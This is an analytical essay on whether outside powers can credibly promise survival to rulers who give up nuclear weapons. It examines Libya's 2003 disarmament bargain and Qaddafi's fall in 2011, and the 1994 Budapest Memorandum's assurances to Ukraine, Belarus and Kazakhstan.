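A third party could guarantee the bargain. Barbara Walter, a political scientist, argues that outside powers can help end civil wars by guaranteeing each side's security. Pauly points out that states in a dispute have no authority above them to play this role. A guarantor between states needs the strength to resist the state that made the promise and a reason to do so. Qatar could not fully protect a 2023 prisoner deal between the United States and Iran from American pressure. It was holding $6 billion of Iranian money under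 the deal, and it refroze the funds when the United States pressed it to. A stronger guarantor might do better, but the ruler would depend on that guarantor for his survival.

Ratification can turn one leader's promise into a national commitment. It also makes potential spoilers in the legislature take a position before the ruler disarms. But they may vote no, and the ruler would learn more about his prospects from a public defeat than from a private assurance. A later government can also withdraw from a ratified agreement. Kydd and McManus assume that leaders who break public assurances are punished politically at home, but Cebul and colleagues note that other researchers doubt whether the prospect of such punishment does much to make a promise believable.

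Pauly proposes more modest legal measures for sanctions. Legislatures can allow the president to waive them, or can set them to expire unless they are renewed. Neither measure would protect a ruler from an attack.

The ruler could also keep some of his capability, such as trained scientists or part of a civilian nuclear industry, so that he can resume the programme if the other side cheats. Pauly argues that promises between equals are easier to believe because each can punish the other for breaking them. Retained capability makes an unequal relationship slightly more equal. In the example of a prize worth 100, it could keep the foreign power's chance of winning at 50% after the deal instead of letting it rise to 70%, which would be enough to save the bargain.

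However, the capability that reassures the ruler may alarm everyone else. Pauly cites Tristan Volpe's work on states that use their ability to build a bomb as a bargaining tool. States with too little of this ability can't make a believable threat to build one, while those with too much can't make a believable promise to stop short.

A strong state can also build a reputation for leaving compliant rulers alone, which is the solution Cebul and colleagues favour. This takes a long time, and a government that has shown restraint for years can't guarantee that its successor will. Pauly thinks other measures can sometimes make up for a bad reputation. Iran, for example, made its 2015 nuclear deal four years after Qaddafi's fall.

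### How sure does a ruler have to be?

Pauly sees a concession as a bet, so a promise can work without being perfectly believable. A ruler concedes if *q*, his estimate of the chance that the promise will hold, is high enough. But more pressure helps only if it lowers the *q* he needs by more than it lowers his actual estimate.

Pauly lists Libya, Iran, Ukraine and, by some accounts, Iraq as victims of broken assurances. One might expect such cases to be rare, because rulers should turn down promises they don't believe. These governments may have misjudged the risk, or judged it correctly and been unlucky.

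Pauly also argues that some assurance is always necessary, because nobody gives in if they are certain to be punished anyway. The hardest case for him is Iran, which scaled back its weapons work in 2003 after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. He answers that the concession was only partial and Iran then began to look for assurances. A severe enough threat may therefore win some restraint without a promise, but a ruler may be unwilling to give up the rest of his programme until he has one.

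## What was Qaddafi promised in 2003, and why did it not protect him in 2011?

Muammar Qaddafi gave up his weapons programmes in December 2003. In October 2011, after months of Western air strikes on his forces, rebels captured and killed him. Whether the United States and Britain betrayed him depends on what they promised, and they put very little of it in writing. Nobody outside Libya knows what became of the regime's files after the war, so the history of the talks rests mostly on the recollections of American and British officials, and of Libyans who later spoke to researchers and journalists.

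### Washington stops demanding his removal

In 1984 the CIA judged that "no course of action short of stimulating Qaddafi's fall" would change Libyan policy for long. According to Pauly, American policy roughly followed that judgment until 1998. The Lockerbie bombing of December 1988 made the policy harder to abandon, because it killed 189 Americans whose families became a lobby that no administration could ignore. When Libya sought talks in 1992, the George H. W. Bush administration refused under pressure from the families. A Libyan official later explained that while Washington seemed bent on overthrowing the regime, his country had little to gain and potentially a lot to lose from surrendering its nuclear project. In 1997 Libya ordered centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

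The United States and Britain broke the deadlock by setting separate conditions for lifting UN and American sanctions. In August 1998 they offered to lift UN sanctions if Libya handed over the two Lockerbie suspects, but American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999 and later agreed to pay up to $10 million to each victim's family.

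Even in this first bargain, Qaddafi received a promise about his regime. In 1999 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, wrote to him that the Lockerbie suspects would "not be used to undermine the Libyan regime". MEES's *UN Releases Annan Letter Concerning Lockerbie Trial* (2000) reports that the UN released the letter in August 2000. The letter addressed Qaddafi's fear more directly than most of what he got later. But it covered only the treatment of two prisoners, and Annan commanded no army that could attack or defend Qaddafi.

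Washington had now dropped its demand that Qaddafi go, but it still threatened to remove him if he refused its other demands. Secret talks began in May 1999, stopped during the 2000 election campaign and resumed in October 2001. William Burns, the American diplomat who led them that autumn, recalls telling the Libyans that "we had no interest in regime change". But Libya's foreign minister said that Bush had warned that same year, through the president of Algeria, that he would destroy the weapons himself if Qaddafi did not get rid of them.

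While Qaddafi's envoys talked, Libya prepared for the talks to fail by paying A. Q. Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

### The secret talks of 2003

In March 2003, as the United States went to war with Iraq, Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and intelligence chief Musa Kusa told MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. They asked the British to bring in the Americans. Bush and Blair agreed to find out whether the Libyans were serious, and gave the job to Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6.

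The Libyans wanted something before they disarmed. At the first meeting, in April, Kusa suggested that Libya would end its programmes in return for a "sign of good faith", but he did not mention inspections. According to Tobey, Kappes replied that the United States would offer nothing until it had verified the disarmament. The Libyans also asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees, and were told they would have to give up the weapons first. Two more meetings in Europe made little progress.

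In September he met Kappes in the office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He denounced the West for nearly fifteen minutes, then calmed down and said he wanted to "clean the file". He became angry again at the idea of inspections, but said "visits" by technical experts might be acceptable.

The breakthrough in the talks came after CIA informants in Khan's network learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 3 October 2003 it docked at Taranto, Italy, where the authorities removed five containers of parts labelled as used machinery. John Bolton, a hard-line State Department official who knew nothing of the talks, planned a press conference to celebrate the seizure, but George Tenet, the CIA director, stopped him. Allen instead told the Libyans about it privately, and within two weeks they let in a team of American and British experts.

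During that visit the Libyans talked about their missiles and chemical weapons but hid much of the nuclear programme. On 20 November, at a hotel in the English Cotswolds, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with Matuq Matuq, the head of Libya's nuclear programme. He also brought a message from Bush expressing a "personal desire for friendship". When the experts returned in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a bomb and handed over a warhead design.

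On 16 December officials from the three countries spent six hours in London arguing over the text of an announcement. The Libyans tried to start with sanctions, and their draft mentioned no banned weapons. American troops had captured Saddam Hussein three days earlier. Qaddafi now suggested a delay and asked for assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him.

Blair spoke to Qaddafi by telephone for about half an hour. Qaddafi said he feared that the Americans would attack once he admitted to having the weapons. Blair told him that Washington and London would respond positively if he was explicit about the programmes and about eliminating them. Pauly adds that Blair assured Qaddafi he would not share Saddam's fate. If Pauly is right, this was the most direct promise of personal safety in the negotiation, but Tobey's account of the call includes only the promise of a positive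 response.

Blair's call probably took place on 18 December. Pauly's narrative dates it to the 17th, but his table of meetings lists it on the 18th. In Tobey's day-by-day account, the negotiators flew home on the 17th, Blair called at about noon on the 18th, and the Libyans sent two new drafts later that day. That sequence leads directly to the announcement on the 19th, which Libya's foreign minister delivered and Qaddafi endorsed in a single written sentence.

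### What Libya asked for and what it got

Bush and Blair responded publicly the same evening, in statements reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Libya declares its intention to dismantle its Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). Bush said that Libya could "regain a secure and respected place among the nations", and Blair said that its actions entitled it to rejoin the international community. Neither man promised not to attack Libya or to leave Qaddafi in power. Bush did not promise to stay out of Libya's politics either, and he offered to help Libyans "build a more free and prosperous country" if Libya pursued internal reform.

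Libya's government said it had become convinced during the Lockerbie settlement that the Americans and British had no "secret agenda" against it. Since then, it said, they had held out the prospect of defensive weapons, great economic benefits and places for Libyan students at Western universities. The government did not list a guarantee of survival among these rewards, although Qaddafi would have had little reason to say publicly that he needed one.

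| What Libya wanted | What it got | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A non-aggression pact with the United States | Statements that Washington did not seek regime change | Spoken |
| A similar promise from Britain | A mutual promise not to use force | Written, in 2006 |
| An end to sanctions | Suspension of UN sanctions in 1999, an end to most American ones by 2005 and to most of the rest in 2006 | Official decisions |
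| Normal relations | Full diplomatic ties with Britain in 1999 and with the United States in 2006 | Official decisions |
| Help with defence | A British promise to help strengthen Libya's defences | Written, in 2006 |
| Protection from a revolt | No promise to defend the regime | None |

Libya did get sanctions relief, but slowly. One of the last steps came in May 2006, when Bush certified that Libya had not supported terrorism in the previous six months. This opened the way to ending the remaining trade restrictions, including the ban on American arms exports (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

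Libya had carried out its side of the deal much sooner. In January 2004 an American military aircraft flew out two tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, along with missile guidance sets and key centrifuge parts. By September everything Libya had bought from Khan was gone.

### The Joint Letter of 2006

Britain was the only one of the two governments that negotiated the deal with Libya to put a promise of non-aggression in writing. On 26 June 2006 Kim Howells, a junior Foreign Office minister, and Libya's secretary for European affairs signed the Joint Letter on Peace and Security in Tripoli. Britain and Libya promised not to use force against each other and to settle differences "through dialogue and direct negotiation". The International Atomic Energy Agency circulated the full text, in French, at Libya's request in *Communication reçue de la mission permanente de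 la Jamahiriya arabe libyenne* (2006).

In one paragraph, Britain and Libya recalled their commitment not to organise, encourage or take part in civil unrest or terrorism against each other, and not to tolerate organised preparations for it. In another, they undertook to respect non-interference in each other's domestic affairs. Britain therefore promised more than a negative assurance. On a plain reading, its promise ruled out at least some kinds of help to Libyan rebels five years later.

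Britain's agreement with Libya still had large gaps. The two governments described their commitment on civil unrest as an existing one, so it gave Qaddafi little new protection. They ruled out force against either state's territory or independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. That wording closely follows the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council authorise force. They also affirmed a duty to promote respect for human rights, which a British minister could later cite against a ruler who attacked his own people.

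In the letter, Britain did not promise to send troops if someone attacked Libya, or to protect the government from its own citizens. Its pledge to go to the Security Council over a chemical or biological attack was weak because any other permanent member could veto action. The two governments also did not agree on how long the promises would last or what would happen if one of them broke its word.

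An American official told Nguyen it was premature to consider any arrangement that would directly involve the United States. Qaddafi therefore had no written promise of non-aggression from the country most able to overthrow him.

### Regrets in Tripoli

Libyan officials were unhappy with the bargain long before the revolt. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed many of them in 2005 and 2006, and in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* she reports that they felt "cheated and humiliated". The economic revival they had hoped for had not come. They complained that other governments treated them as second-class participants at international meetings, and resented the suggestion that Libya had disarmed because it feared ending up like Iraq.

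Some of these complaints may have come too early, since Washington did not restore full relations until May 2006. But they also reflect how vague the bargain was. Braut-Hegghammer found that Libya wanted a strong commitment to the regime's survival and did not get one. American and British negotiators had signalled that their governments would sell Libya military equipment, but it remains unclear exactly what they promised or how each side understood it.

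Saif al-Islam said that one of the hardest considerations for his father was that giving up the nuclear programme might make it easier for Western powers to support a popular uprising against him. If Saif was right, Qaddafi foresaw the danger that eventually destroyed him and accepted a deal that left him largely exposed to it.

### Why did he agree?

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, gave force much of the credit for Libya's disarmament. During the 2004 election campaign, Cheney called it "one of the great by-products" of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He often pointed out that Qaddafi's announcement came only days after Saddam's capture. However, the Libyans had already admitted to their nuclear weapons programme by 12 December, the day before the capture, and news of it made Qaddafi hesitate.

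The invasion itself is harder to dismiss as a cause. The British ambassador to Libya believed that the important decisions came before it, and the approach to MI6 seems to support him. But war was clearly coming by March 2003, so fear of it may well have led Qaddafi to make contact then. There is better evidence against the Iraq explanation from 1999, four years before the invasion, when the Libyans offered to discuss their chemical weapons, according to the American official who led the first secret talks.

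A second explanation gives more weight to sanctions and diplomacy. Unemployment in Libya was 25% in 2003, and the oil industry badly needed foreign investment. Kappes recalled seeing a modern clinic standing idle for lack of trained staff. He thought the Libyans wanted Western education and investment, and that they shared an enemy with the United States in Islamic extremism. He also thought they were impressed by how quickly American forces had overthrown the Taliban in Afghanistan. Burns also thought fear played some part but doubted that Iraq was decisive. He believed Qaddafi needed a way out after years of sanctions and isolation, and that the talks gave him one he could defend.

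Economic pressure better explains why Qaddafi wanted a deal than why he made one in December 2003. By then, Libya had been under American sanctions for decades, and the UN had suspended its own sanctions more than four years earlier.

That autumn, the other side learned more about Libya's nuclear programme. The Libyans let in the first team of experts within two weeks of learning that the ship had been seized, and gave up the warhead design within about three weeks of hearing the recording of Khan. Tobey argues that accurate intelligence probably persuaded the Libyans that they could not finish the programme.

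Pauly thinks the disclosures also reassured Qaddafi, since the Americans could have publicised the seizure if they had wanted a pretext for war. Saif gave a similar account of his father's thinking. But Kappes used the same evidence as a threat, reminding Kusa that in other circumstances Colin Powell, the secretary of state, might have talked about it at the UN, as he had about Iraq's supposed weapons. So it is hard to say how much of the disclosures' effect came from reassurance and how much from the danger of exposure.

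Braut-Hegghammer adds that the programme was failing anyway, with one initiative after another collapsing, mostly because the Libyan state was too weak to run them. If Qaddafi knew this, he was giving up little. Saif and Matuq both told her that Libya had been about five years from being able to build a bomb. They had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since a more valuable programme would have deserved a larger reward. But Libya was still paying large sums for equipment not long before it gave the programme up.

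Pauly's best evidence that threats were not enough comes from the period after September 2001. The danger from the United States rose sharply, but Qaddafi kept buying from Khan and conceded only after the Americans and British had begun to reassure him. This suggests that fear alone does not explain his decision, but it doesn't prove that the assurances were decisive, because the loss of the ship had also made refusing much worse for him.

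### The revolt and the decision to intervene

Protests broke out in the eastern city of Benghazi on 15 February 2011, and violence spread across the country. The Security Council met within days and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. According to a United Nations summary of the meeting, Libya's own representative welcomed the referral, called for an end to the "fascist regime in Tripoli" and urged army officers to side with the people.

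On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised governments to take all necessary measures to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. American, British and French forces began attacking Qaddafi's military two days later, and NATO soon took over the campaign. The rebels captured Tripoli in August. On 20 October, after an air strike on Qaddafi's convoy, they caught him outside Sirte, his home town, and killed him.

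The White House had held a series of meetings on whether to intervene, which several participants later described in memoirs. Defence secretary Robert Gates and vice president Joe Biden were among those against, while secretary of state Hillary Clinton and UN ambassador Susan Rice were among those in favour. Pauly compared the memoirs and found that the 2003 bargain had played almost no role in the debate.

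When President Barack Obama asked his senior advisers for their views at a crucial meeting, none appears to have mentioned the bargain or nuclear proliferation. The subject came up only when he asked the junior staff sitting behind them, a few of whom worried that attacking Libya might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons to deter the United States. The discussion then moved on to the benefits of supporting democracy in the region. Only three of the memoirs, by Obama, Burns and the White House adviser Samantha Power, refer to proliferation. *New York Times* reporters interviewed more than half a dozen participants and found that nobody had discussed what other governments that Washington wanted to disarm might conclude from the decision.

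Memoirs are selective, and officials who helped to overthrow Qaddafi had little reason to dwell on earlier promises to him. Pauly notes that the official documents may change the picture when they become available. But his finding is plausible, because participants believed that Qaddafi was about to massacre his own people, and Obama felt that European allies had "jammed" him by calling publicly for action. The secrecy of the original talks may also have contributed. Bush had told very few officials about them, to keep opponents from wrecking them, and most of those who had given or heard the assurances were out of government by 2011. Burns was an exception. He wrote that Qaddafi had kept his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons, but had continued to rule with "weirdness and repression".

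Obama's advisers do not seem to have considered the promise at all, whereas the theory of commitment problems would lead us to expect a calculated breach. For a ruler who relies on a promise, having it overlooked may be worse than a calculated breach, because a government cannot weigh the consequences of breaking a promise that nobody brings up.

Before the bombing, Obama publicly offered Qaddafi a last chance to pull back his forces and respect the protesters. Obama later wrote that the Pentagon was already waiting for his order. Pauly argues that the ultimatum contained no assurance, so Qaddafi had little reason to think obeying would save him.

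### Did they betray him?

Pauly concludes that in 2011 Britain reneged on a written commitment and the United States on an unwritten one. The case against Britain is easier to make. Britain had promised not to use force against Libya and had referred to an earlier commitment not to encourage civil unrest there, but it then bombed the Libyan government's forces in support of a revolt.

Nobody had promised to protect Qaddafi from his own people, but his complaint would have been that the West attacked him, not that it failed to rescue him. A promise not to attack doesn't ordinarily lapse because the other party faces a rebellion, and the American assurances about regime change, as Burns and others recall them, included no exception for revolts.

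The American assurances had no end date either, which makes the American case harder to judge. When Burns said in 2001 that the United States had no interest in regime change, he was describing current policy. Qaddafi might reasonably have taken this as a commitment for as long as he stayed disarmed, but an American lawyer could just as reasonably say that a statement of current policy binds nobody ten years later. The ambiguity suited both sides in 2003, since Bush might not have been able to make a precise promise, and a precise refusal might have ended the talks.

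Britain has a better legal defence in the Security Council's authorisation. The promise in the Joint Letter followed the UN Charter, so force that the Council approved arguably did not break it. But this made the promise of little use to Qaddafi, because the exception depended partly on the votes of the governments he was worried about. Britain and the United States both have permanent seats on the Council, and both voted for the resolution. He had to rely on Russia or China to veto it, and both abstained.

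The campaign also achieved more than the Security Council had authorised. Resolution 1973 approved the protection of civilians but did not call for Qaddafi's removal. Supporters of the campaign could answer that civilians would not be safe while he remained in power. If they are right, almost any promise to spare a violent ruler can fail once he faces a serious revolt.

Qaddafi himself had broken part of the bargain. After his fall, Libya's interim government found several hundred undeclared chemical munitions filled with mustard agent. The violation weakens his moral claim to the other side's good faith, but it can't explain the decision to intervene, because the American and British experts had missed the munitions and apparently nobody in Washington knew about them.

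To protect Qaddafi from what happened in 2011, the United States and Britain would have had to promise to stay out of a Libyan civil war whatever he did to his opponents and however the Security Council voted. An elected government probably would not have signed that, and would have been even less likely to keep its word while Benghazi was under threat. There are also strong moral reasons against such a promise, since the ruler's subjects would suffer for it.

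Whether keeping the nuclear programme would have saved him is a separate question. When Libya disarmed, it had only small numbers of working centrifuges, and it had tested them without uranium. In late 2001 the CIA estimated that Libya might produce enough uranium for one warhead by 2007. Saif and Matuq's estimate implied a date of about 2008, which Braut-Hegghammer considers unrealistic. Both estimates assumed that Libya could keep buying what it needed. But by the end of 2003 the CIA had penetrated Khan's network, and arrests on three continents later broke it up.

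If Qaddafi had refused the deal, he would have had to finish an exposed programme without his main supplier and under continuing American sanctions, while the Bush administration was looking for other governments to disarm. He might have faced an attack long before 2011. A finished bomb could perhaps have kept foreign aircraft away, but it would not have stopped Libyans from rebelling, and he could hardly have used it on Benghazi. The bargain may even have lengthened his rule. North Korean officials have still cited his death as a reason to keep their own weapons, but they are in a much stronger position than he was because they already have bombs.

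## Whom did the Budapest Memorandum protect, and from what?

In Budapest on 5 December 1994, the American, Russian and British leaders signed assurances to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil. The assurances included a written promise of non-aggression, which Qaddafi never got from the United States. The three countries received nearly identical texts, but their leaders fared very differently. Comparing them helps to show what a promise to a country does for its ruler.

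### What the three countries inherited

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) puts it at about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, and about 2,500 shorter-range tactical ones. Kazakhstan had 104 of the largest Soviet missiles, which could carry up to ten warheads each, and some 40 bombers. Belarus had 81 single-warhead mobile missiles.

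Control of the weapons was less clear. Under an agreement of December 1991, the Russian president would decide whether to use them, in agreement with the leaders of the other three countries. Ukrainian officers soon took over the daily running of the missiles in Ukraine, but both governments said that a launch needed orders from Russian headquarters as well as from the Ukrainian president.

American officials assumed that Russian troops guarded the warheads in storage, until Ukrainian officials mentioned in the autumn of 1993 that the only Russian forces in Ukraine belonged to the Black Sea Fleet. Russian commanders, who had served alongside the Ukrainian officers in charge, seemed fairly relaxed about this, but they had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

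Belarus and Kazakhstan reached terms with Russia fairly quickly. Ukraine held out for answers about what would protect it afterwards, who would pay it for the uranium in the warheads, who would pay for destroying the missiles and bombers, and how and where all this would happen.

### How American officials wrote the promise

James Baker, secretary of state under George H. W. Bush, at first did not want to promise Ukraine anything, because he expected other former Soviet republics to ask for the same. James Timbie, a State Department adviser, suggested collecting existing American promises in one document. The United States had already said that it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 accord on European security, it had also promised to respect other countries' borders and to refrain from force and economic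 coercion. Baker agreed on the condition that the document add no new promises.

American officials wanted to keep the Budapest Memorandum out of the Senate, so State Department lawyers checked that its wording made the commitments political, and officials were careful to say "assurances" and not "guarantees". When Ukraine's deputy foreign minister proposed a treaty on security guarantees in July 1993, the Americans strongly objected.

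The *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), the text that Ukraine received, still reflects Baker's condition. The three powers use the word "reaffirm" in each of the first five paragraphs. The sixth and last is the only one in which they make a promise without that word.

| Paragraph | What the United States, Russia and Britain promised Ukraine | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Negative assurance, in broad terms |
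| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against its territory or independence, and not to use weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter | Negative assurance |
| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to subordinate its sovereign rights to their own interest | Negative assurance, extended to economic pressure |
| 4 | To seek immediate Security Council action to help it if it suffers or faces aggression with nuclear weapons | Promise to ask the Council for help |
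| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state | Negative assurance about nuclear weapons |
| 6 | To consult if a question arises about these commitments | Promise to talk |

None of these is a positive guarantee. If Russia attacked with conventional weapons, the United States and Britain owed Ukraine only a consultation. Even after a nuclear attack, they would only have had to seek action from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The Ukrainians cared a good deal about the sixth paragraph, which gave them a way to raise complaints, but the signatories set no deadline for consulting and no penalty for refusing.

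Ukraine's government nonetheless treated the memorandum as a treaty and published it in its collection of international treaties. It registered the text with the United Nations only in October 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea.

### Fuel, debt relief and dismantlement money

The material terms were much more precise. In January 1994 Clinton, Boris Yeltsin of Russia and Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine signed the Trilateral Statement. They agreed that over ten months Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send back reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of money, so the United States gave it a $60 million advance on a uranium purchase already agreed. The United States also committed at least $175 million to help destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. By March, planned US aid to Ukraine totaled $700 million,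 including support for economic and political reform.

The presidents put two further terms in private letters. Kravchuk promised to hand over every warhead by 1 June 1996. He did not want Ukrainians to know the date because it was much earlier than the seven-year deadline he had agreed to in public. Yeltsin promised to pay Ukraine for the tactical warheads it had given up in 1992, but wanted this kept quiet in case other republics asked for the same. The two governments soon agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt as payment.

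Trains then carried warheads to Russia and fuel back to Ukraine on a monthly schedule, so either side could stop if the other did. A dispute over the debt write-off threatened to delay the last warheads in May 1996, but the two governments resolved it in time, and the final trains left on 31 May. After that, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold, although Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders still had to last indefinitely.

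### A promise to countries, not to their leaders

The three powers did not promise in any of the memorandum's six paragraphs to keep a president in office, stay out of Ukrainian elections or help a government facing a revolt.

In May 1992 the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan each wrote to Bush, pledging to eliminate the nuclear weapons in their countries. Two of them, Kravchuk of Ukraine and Stanislav Shushkevich of Belarus, had lost power by the time of the signing in Budapest.

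The closest thing to a personal reward that Pifer describes for any of them is a presidential visit. In January 1994 the White House offered Kravchuk a short stop by Clinton in Kyiv, partly in recognition of his role in the talks. When Clinton arrived, Kravchuk was having second thoughts, and Clinton warned him that backing out would badly damage relations with the United States. Kravchuk signed the agreement in Moscow two days later and visited Washington in March. In July he lost the presidential election to Leonid Kuchma, his former prime minister. American officials thought Kravchuk had done what he promised, but Washington took no public position on the election. The nuclear deal did not prevent his defeat, though it may not have caused it either, since the economy was in near free fall.

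As prime minister, Kuchma had said that Ukraine should "confirm itself temporarily as a nuclear state". As president, he persuaded parliament to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed the memorandum in Budapest and stayed in office until 2005. The bargain outlasted the presidency of his predecessor, who had negotiated it, which is a point in favour of making promises to countries rather than to their rulers.

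Nursultan Nazarbayev remained president of Kazakhstan until 2019, and Alexander Lukashenko, who became president of Belarus in 1994, was still in power three decades later. The assurances can't explain their long rule, because Ukraine received the same ones and changed presidents repeatedly. A proper explanation would have to include how the two men ran elections and their security services and how they handled relations with Moscow, none of which the memorandum covers.

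A promise not to invade a country can still protect its leader indirectly, since invaders often remove the government. When Russian troops advanced on Kyiv in 2022, the danger to Ukraine was hard to separate from the danger to its president, Volodymyr Zelensky. But the threat to Kravchuk came from voters, and a promise not to invade could not protect him from losing an election.

### Belarus and economic coercion

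In December 2007 the Lukashenko government's ambassador to Washington argued that American sanctions broke the promise in the memorandum's third paragraph not to use economic coercion. David Kramer, a State Department official, replied that American actions were "wholly consistent with our political commitments and our obligations", according to Charter 97 (2007), a Belarusian opposition news site.

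According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), the quarrel grew in 2008, when new sanctions on Belarusian companies led Belarus and the United States to recall their ambassadors, and the State Department decided to close its embassy in Minsk before Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, reversed the decision. The Foreign Ministry of Belarus has called American restrictions an "egregious violation" of the memorandum. Belarus evidently still had a little nuclear leverage after giving up its missiles. In 2011 the ministry's spokesman, Andrei Savinykh, said that Belarus would resume nuclear cooperation projects with the United States if the coercion stopped, Charter 97 reported.

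The two governments disagreed partly about whether the promise was legally binding. Savinykh said in 2013 that it was, according to Charter 97's *MFA attacks the USA because of sanctions*. Kramer's phrase "political commitments" fits the American position that it was not, and the State Department's lawyers had intended it not to be when they worked on the text. But this is an incomplete defence, since a government can also break a political promise.

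The promise may not cover such sanctions. Savinykh said that the United States had undertaken not to use economic coercion "in any circumstances", but the clause rules out only coercion designed to subordinate a country's sovereign rights to the interest of the country applying it, "and thus to secure advantages of any kind". Minsk could argue that sanctions meant to change how Belarus is governed do this. An American could answer that pressing a government over its treatment of opponents brings the United States no advantage. The wording allows both readings, although the American one seems closer to the clause's purpose.

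According to UDF.by, Shushkevich sided with Washington, saying it had never promised to refrain from sanctions against the Belarusian authorities. He was not neutral about Lukashenko, and the site wrongly says he signed the memorandum, but he identified the difference between a promise to Belarus and a promise to the people running it.

The memorandum had little to do with Washington's decision in 2015 to suspend the sanctions on nine companies. The suspension followed an uneventful presidential election, a general improvement in relations and, most importantly in Carnegie's view, Belarus's position on Russia's actions in Ukraine.

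### Russia breaks its promise

Russia seized Crimea and invaded eastern Ukraine in 2014, then launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Just Security counts both as violations of the memorandum, whose first two paragraphs are hard to read any other way.

Russian leaders have offered several defences. In March 2014, after protests had driven President Viktor Yanukovych from Kyiv, Vladimir Putin suggested that a revolution had produced a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing binding. Sergei Lavrov, his foreign minister, later said that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. In 2022 Putin claimed self-defence, for which the memorandum's second paragraph makes an exception.

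Lavrov's version leaves out most of the document, and Ukraine had not attacked Russia in 2022. Putin's earlier argument bears more directly on survival guarantees, because it treats a promise to a country as a promise to whichever regime governs it. The memorandum did not entitle Yanukovych to anyone's help against the protesters, but by Putin's reasoning his fall cancelled Ukraine's right to its borders. If that reasoning were accepted, a foreign power could escape any such promise by waiting for a revolution or helping to start one.

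The United States and Britain did not attack Ukraine, so they kept their own negative assurances. They also sent weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, which went well beyond what they had committed to in writing in 1994. Many Ukrainians still feel that the signatories let them down, which is understandable given what Ukraine gave up, but the main failure was in how little the document promised and in Russia's conduct.

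### Would keeping the weapons have stopped Russia?

Putin would probably have been more cautious in 2014 if Ukraine had had a reliable nuclear arsenal. Some officials in the Bush administration had wanted Ukraine to keep its weapons as protection against a resurgent Russia. Baker thought that a nuclear rivalry between Russia and its neighbours would be worse, and nobody in the government challenged him.

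But Ukraine did not have a reliable arsenal to keep. Soon after independence, senior officers of the rocket army in Ukraine met with foreign and defence ministry officials to go through what an independent force would need. Ukraine would have to build its own system for controlling and launching the missiles. The warheads had a service life of no more than 10 to 15 years, and many would expire by the late 1990s. Ukraine would have to dispose of old warheads and produce tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion but decays over time. It also had no test site and no data from Soviet tests. Pifer estimates that an independent force would have cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions, at a time when the economy was collapsing.

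Ukraine might have solved these problems with enough time and money, since it had built some of the missiles itself, had the expertise to maintain a missile force and physically held the warheads. But Russia and the United States would have opposed the attempt. Russia was not prepared to accept a nuclear-armed Ukraine, and Pifer thinks that trying to keep the weapons might have caused a crisis. Ukraine would also have lost much of the Western aid and political support that it received in the later 1990s. It would have been weakest while it was still trying to make the weapons usable, which is also when Russia would have had most reason to act.

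Pifer, an American diplomat and former ambassador to Ukraine, argued in 2011 that keeping the weapons would have brought Ukraine little or no real benefit, partly because few people at the time saw much risk of a major war with Russia. That judgment now looks wrong, but his stronger argument, that Ukraine faced technical and financial obstacles to keeping the weapons, still holds. Ukraine's more realistic alternative was perhaps to hold out for a better promise, but the Americans had already refused a treaty, and the warheads were losing their bargaining value as they aged.

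### Ukraine's demand for something stronger

Zelensky regularly cites the memorandum as an example of what not to sign. In his New Year address on 31 December 2025, he said that the US Congress and European parliaments must ratify guarantees against another Russian attack, and that "the Budapest memorandum will not suit Ukraine", according to UNN's *My signature will be under a strong agreement*.

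A week later in Paris, Ukraine's allies backed a framework of guarantees that would start after a ceasefire. They agreed to keep arming and training Ukraine's forces, which would remain the first line of defence, and to join American-led monitoring. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, said Britain and France would set up military hubs across Ukraine. But AP's *What to know about Ukraine allies' security guarantees* (2026) notes that the framework did not include binding commitments, and that any European deployment would need approval from lawmakers in many countries.

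The order of events was also in dispute. Early in 2026 Zelensky told Politico that the Americans had prepared guarantees but wanted Ukraine to settle the question of territory first. УНІАН's *У нас вже був Будапештський меморандум* ("We already had the Budapest Memorandum") reported that he wanted the guarantees signed before any peace deal. His concern is understandable, because territory, like a warhead, is hard to get back once a government has handed it over.

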